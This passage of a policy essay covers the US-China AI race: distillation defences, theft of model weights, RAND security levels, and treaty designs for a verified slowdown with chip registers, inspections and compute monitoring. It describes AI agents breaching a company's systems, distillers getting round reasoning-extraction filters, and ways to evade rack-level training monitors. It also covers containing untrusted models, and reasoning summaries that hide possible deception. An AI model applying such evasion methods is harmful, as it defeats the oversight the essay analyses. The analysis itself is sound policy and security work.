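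In September, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That is hard to reconcile with his warning in June that China getting ahead was America's biggest risk. It may also be wrong, because a student model can train further on problems with checkable answers, as R1 did, and end up better than its teacher.

### The crackdown of 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new defences had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90 to 99%. Claude now shows summaries of its reasoning, and filters detect attempts to extract the original reasoning. Anthropic also bans suspicious accounts, in some cases within two hours of an attack. It says it has turned away paying traffic totalling trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure use.

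These are Anthropic's own early figures, and they measure the data collected, not the effect on Chinese models. Other American companies would also have to act. When Anthropic's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker protection.

Better defences against distillation may already be slowing Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that these defences were part of the reason Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. The new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses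 all its computing power abroad. But that forecast is about chips, not distillation, and one late model could have other causes.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would set Chinese laboratories back temporarily and hurt independent ones more than large companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. Zhipu's delay fits that prediction. Laboratories can also learn from open-weight models, which are easier to modify and need no American account, as Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today*. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so learning from them would help weaker laboratories catch up with Moonshot more than it would help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic.

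Washington had taken little formal action by mid-October. The administration had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A Senate defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using many Chinese models, or models substantially derived from them. The bill might protect the military, but it would not stop anyone from distilling Claude.

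### Theft

Distillers copy a model's behavior, but thieves could take the model itself or the designs and methods behind it. In the clearest court case, which concerned designs, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while building ties with Chinese technology companies. American companies also accuse people hired by their domestic rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before leaving for OpenAI.

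On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, while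 Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The start-up's intrusion took half a day, and a foreign intelligence service would have much more time and money. Salary records and internal messages could also help such a service decide which employees to approach. The intrusion does not show that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal, however, since a company can guard them far more closely than its payroll.

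### Security before speed

Safety hawks who put security first argue that if China can steal the weights of each new American model, each American advance also gives China a better model. If each theft takes a month, China's best model stays one month behind the best American model, released or unreleased, even if American companies work twice as fast. Working faster then makes both countries' models more dangerous without extending America's lead.

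Accelerationists can point out that stolen models soon go out of date and that the United States has far more chips to run its own. But a thief who got in once may get in again, and a single theft could be enough if the stolen model could do most AI research.

The standard guide to protecting AI models from theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defines five levels of security, each based on the kind of attacker it could probably stop.

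| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
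| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If China's leaders believed that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they would make stealing it a top priority, so American companies would need the fifth level of security.

American AI companies probably fall well short of the security needed to withstand a determined Chinese operation. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that targeted the company. This roughly matches RAND's third security level, with gaps. Companies have good reason to keep many later improvements secret, so outsiders cannot rate their current security precisely, but it would be rash to assume that any could withstand such an operation.

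### What the highest level would cost

Some of RAND's recommendations are fairly cheap. Companies can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and pay outsiders to test the defences. They can also limit how fast data leaves the building. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion weights takes up one byte, the file is three terabytes and would take 35 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabyte a second. The same connection could still carry more than 150,000 words a second to customers.

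The fifth level is much harder to reach. Researchers would train and study models on networks cut off from the outside world, and companies would have to invent some of the hardware. In 2024 RAND's team thought no company could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Getting there would take years, while leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Companies that wait for a clear danger before starting would therefore finish too late.

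Equipment and guards would cost money, but slower research might do the country more harm. Suppose isolation slowed American work by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The United States would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the precautions would save at least as much of the lead as they gave up if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. They might not reduce the risk that much at a company that is already hard to steal from, but they would reduce it far more at one that a state could steal from almost at will.

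### Would a stolen model be useful?

There is some historical reason to doubt that stealing technology lets a country catch up. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that advanced weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships before the First World War. China has struggled much more to match the American F-22 fighter, particularly its engines, despite extensive cyber-espionage.

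Gilli and Gilli argue that much of the knowledge behind a modern weapon is not written down. It is held by teams that have spent years solving thousands of small problems together, and by suppliers who can make parts precisely enough. A thief who gets the drawings still lacks that experience and the factories. The Soviet Union faced a milder form of this problem with the atomic bomb.

The argument applies well to the files Ding took, because someone who has plans for an AI supercomputer still has to manufacture the chips. It also applies partly to distillation, because the copier needs a good model and has to know how to train it.

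It applies much less to weights. A stolen F-22 design is a set of instructions for building an aircraft, but a file of weights is the finished product. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and use it without knowing how Moonshot trained it. Some outside hosts run open models badly, so a little expertise is necessary, but Chinese laboratories clearly have it.

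Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies to stolen models, so a thief's gains would be limited. The weights alone don't reveal how to build the next model, and with roughly a sixth of America's compute, China could not run as many copies to do AI research. But a hacking operation might need only a few copies. A thief could also train another model on the stolen one's outputs, including all of its reasoning and every probability it assigns, and defences against distillation could not prevent this.

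### What secrecy would cost

Tight security could also make AI less safe, because outside researchers need access to find faults that the developers have missed or would rather not discuss. A laboratory at RAND's fifth security level, like the Manhattan Project, could ask few outsiders to check its safety work. Each of the outside evaluators Amodei wants would also be another person a foreign agency could try to recruit.

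Anthropic already replaces Claude's reasoning with a summary as a defence against distillation, but this also hides from independent researchers some of the text in which they might notice deception. Open-weight models let academics study how a model works inside, which is one of the better arguments for publishing them.

Companies have good reason to be selective about what they keep secret. They can withhold model weights and the methods that make models more capable while publishing test results, incidents and safety techniques. Evaluators can work inside a company's secure site, under the same restrictions as employees, and report their conclusions without taking any protected material out. It is less clear whether companies should publish research that helps both safety and capability, such as a better way to make a model follow instructions. A company might also call embarrassing results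 a security risk, so someone outside it would have to review what it withheld.

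## A verified slowdown: AI 2040 and other treaty designs

Chip controls and better security may slow a rival, but neither government can use them to verify that the other is holding back. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors, monitoring equipment and a plan for dealing with cheating. *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario subtitled *Plan A* and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes these in unusual detail. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

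Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Lawfare that it "assumes the government does what we recommend that they do". This assumption covers only the American government, while China follows its own interests in the scenario and cheats when cheating is to its advantage.

### Plan A, year by year

In the scenario, the American president proposes joint regulation to China in 2029, after several frightening incidents with AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors think China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

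Each country then declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following sales records. All the chips go into licensed data centres that the other country can audit, and companies may train models only there.

Companies must also publish their research, but not their model weights. This is meant to weaken their incentive to look for better algorithms, since competitors would get every discovery immediately. Progress would then come mostly from adding chips, which inspectors can count.

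In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time. The companies pause in 2035, when the models are about as good as the best human experts. Researchers do not yet trust the models, so they keep them in data centres with outgoing connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. They use the models for alignment research, and development restarts in 2040.

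Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The authors do not want it to take much longer, because agreements break down. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university could train a dangerous model on its own computers, nobody could verify a ban.

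### How many chips could China hide?

Alexander reports that AI 2040 expects 98.5% of existing chips to be found. The plan's supplement on secret projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It puts the chance that the true figure falls in this range at 80%. Finding 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% missing, which is close to the supplement's pessimistic case.

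But Alexander also writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in audited data centres. This does not follow, because Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and at that share, 1.4% of the world's compute would equal more than a quarter of China's. The supplement's median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is more than Chinese companies are known to own today, though only about 0.75% of the world total the scenario assumes for early 2029.

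The authors still think a secret project would fail, because it would have far less compute than the legal ones. They calculate that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement. That estimate depends on how much algorithms improve in the meantime.

### A stricter draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Yudkowsky and Soares. Their draft agreement limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

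| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would ban new models trained with just over a quarter of that compute. People could keep using existing models.

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations, but four years to perform 10²⁴.

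Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, whereas Plan A would let much of it continue in public. They admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist. Plan A describes a similar long halt, called Plan S, and one Plan A author says it "might even be better than Plan A".

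### Chip registers and location checks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the checks in eight proposals, including the draft treaty and a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. That report describes six layers of verification, so that anyone cheating would have to get past several. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals pay most attention to monitoring known chips, although finding hidden ones is harder.

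A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. This is nearly feasible now for new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre if China let them into its own factories.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. That is more than three times the share Plan A expects to miss, though governments could demand sales records that outside researchers cannot see.

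Location checks, which time a chip's reply to a signal, would show whether a registered chip had moved. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so another machine cannot answer in its place. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and the checks don't work on chips that are switched off or too old to have the feature. They could be ready fairly soon for new chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends developing them for export controls first, which would also test them for use in a later treaty.

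### Inspections

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that a closed site has no power. Governments have long experience with this kind of work from arms control, so inspection is the method closest to ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could reliably prevent violations at any site they control, because in the worst case they could cut off its electricity.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so some proposals include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. But inspectors still need a reason to suspect a site, and they cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

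Political obstacles may prevent inspectors from checking some uses of AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons. A treaty could therefore limit how the two countries train models and still leave out much of what their armies do with them.

### Monitoring what chips compute

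The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one. But chips training a large model together must constantly exchange updates, while answering questions takes much less communication between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit the speed of the remaining one. At ten megabytes a second, a rack could probably still serve customers, but sending a full update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than a day.

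A cheat could get round part of this limit by communicating less. The model Covenant-72B was trained as 20 parallel copies that exchanged updates only every 30 steps, with each update compressed to 1/146 of its size. If this worked for a trillion-weight model with four bytes per weight, each update would take about 46 minutes to send. At ten seconds a step, the rack would need only five minutes of calculation between updates, so training would take about ten times as long but would still be possible.

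Inspectors could also record what goes into and out of a data centre and repeat a random sample of the work on their own computers. If they repeated one task in 1,000, someone who cheated on 1,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of getting away with it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone who cheated on 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance, and a large training run would need far more tasks than that.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, which would link each calculation to a particular piece of hardware and a time, and could check that a site ran only approved models.

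Repeating the work usually means giving the inspectors' computers the model and its users' data. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a calculation without revealing the weights, but in one small experiment a proof took over a million times as long as the calculation. Inspectors might also wipe the racks' memory regularly, so that the results of secret training could not build up. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes.

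Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He has recommended grants to organisations that are building it, so he knows the field but may be hopeful about it. His estimate seems plausible for slower networks, cameras and repeated samples. The methods that would best protect companies' secrets seem further from ready, and rivals may not admit inspectors without those protections.

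### Finding hidden data centres

The signs that give away a data centre become much weaker as it gets smaller. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
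| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed every smaller one. Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because they use power steadily. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and investigators would need help from the local utilities.

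The table assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. If a government disguised them, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. This makes a low limit on training hard to enforce. A secret site running 10,000 H100s at half speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which would take the same site more than six years to reach. But the higher limit would also let companies legally train much more capable models.

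Whistleblowers and spies can reveal what no camera would show, such as a false chip count or banned research in a small office. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting employees who check their employers' claims, and warns that self-reporting by companies cannot replace outside oversight. Intelligence agencies are already at work and don't need a treaty, but they depend on someone being willing to talk. The first scientist to defect from the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat did so 17 years after countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

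### Why agreements have a clock

Detection is useful only if the other country still has time to respond. Gan shows how this time could shrink during a pause even if both countries complied. The gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a later breakout would be faster. In the main example, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

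Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. If the chance of detection in time is p, a breakout is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This is no better than 2.5 if p is at least 32%. The chance of detection rises with the amount of monitoring and the time available, so halving the time means doubling the monitoring to keep the same chance. Each country gains only 1.5 from choosing restraint over a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, the agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.9 months.

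| Cost of monitoring | Response time needed | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Half the assumed cost | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Assumed cost | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Twice the assumed cost | 13.8 months | Cannot start |

The figure of 31.8 months is only the point where the model stops applying. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and the time left after that point is too short for a breakout to succeed before development restarts.

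A slow political response could also shorten the agreement. If a government took two months to respond after discovering a breakout, cooperation at the assumed cost would last only until month 10.9. If both countries did the same verified safety research during the pause, cooperation could last until month 25.5, because the agreement would be worth more to them. If the countries had equal compute but a six-month gap in capability, cooperation could not start at the assumed cost, but it could at half that cost.

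Gan invented the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of detection is a weak guarantee, since a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three, and few presidents would accept that risk with superintelligence. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, even though in the main example the original leader restarts after the pause and still finishes first.

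Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main case. But Gan's cheating country secretly restarts a whole national programme, while a country cheating under Plan A would have only its hidden chips. The other side should therefore have much more time to respond, provided the inspectors remain.

The greater danger is that a government might expel the inspectors and seize the chips on its territory. Plan A deliberately lets the stock of chips grow, which the researcher Tom Davidson compares to adding "dry tinder". To address this danger, Plan A would leave each country able to destroy the other's chips. That might deter a seizure, but it could also turn a dispute about inspections into a military crisis.

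### Better algorithms

Counting chips would achieve little if someone found an algorithm that could train a superintelligence on a few of them. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers will probably find such an algorithm if they can keep exchanging ideas, and proposed legal penalties for spreading those ideas. Kokotajlo replied that such penalties would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret laboratories, both governments would learn about any dangerous algorithm found there, and either could then use it in secret.

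Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports publishing research because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. But secret projects could also read the research, and nobody could withdraw it if the policy turned out to be a mistake. Researchers might even work harder if they could publish under their own names. A member of the AI Futures Project has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

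One reader expected regulation to slow algorithmic progress by no more than half. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its model more pleasant to use, and the model also seems slightly smarter. By the time a small, overworked American agency investigates, other companies have copied the method. The reader suggested destroying the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

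The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful in a world with few others. The reader's basic point still seems right, because officials can count machines far more easily than judge which research papers are dangerous. Limits on chips should therefore be the main part of any agreement, with rules on research as a less reliable addition.

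### Who would gain, and who would decide

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract Beijing would be unacceptable in Washington. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But if the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

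AI 2040 can answer that each side should compare the deal with an uncontrolled race. In its view, China would probably lose that race, and the United States might win it and then lose control of the winning model. This persuades only leaders who already believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous. Another reader added that Chinese leaders might care more about their own power than about China's interests. One reply was that losing the race would threaten those leaders too.

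The plan also barely covers how the two governments would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how to make chips visible but includes almost nothing on how the countries would agree on what the chips may do. This gap is serious because, under Plan A, they would have to keep agreeing on when to raise the ceiling. The draft treaty at least proposes an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. It also requires fewer such decisions, since it mostly forbids things.

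Any of these agreements would give governments more power over AI. A reader of the project's announcement expected Washington to take over the AI companies, and doubted that it could make a deal with China while leaving superintelligence in private hands. Others fear mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that regulators could ignore phones and home computers. So far, the largest training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model that way would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organise in secret.

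That answer holds only while dangerous models need a lot of compute. As algorithms improve, regulators would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the draft treaty's 16-chip limit would already affect many universities and small companies. Alexander himself says that stopping this trend completely might require measures that look authoritarian. This is a good reason to use a slowdown for safety research and not to assume it can last indefinitely.

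### What could be built without an agreement

Much of the preparation requires no Chinese consent. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes and offer researchers hardware to test them on. The consortium would also run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Teams of engineers could then try to train a forbidden model there without the monitors noticing, which would test the safeguards much better than evaluating a design on paper. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to improve how they monitor foreign compute.

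Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo asks companies to develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models. He also suggests limits on how companies use their chips, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects the American rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American work. But if China declined, the United States would use up part of its lead.

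A chip register and better monitoring equipment carry much less of that risk. The register would help enforce export controls even without a treaty. It would also be easier to start now than later, because inspectors would have to find every chip sold without a record. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last about a year longer, and engineers could start working to reduce that cost before negotiations begin.
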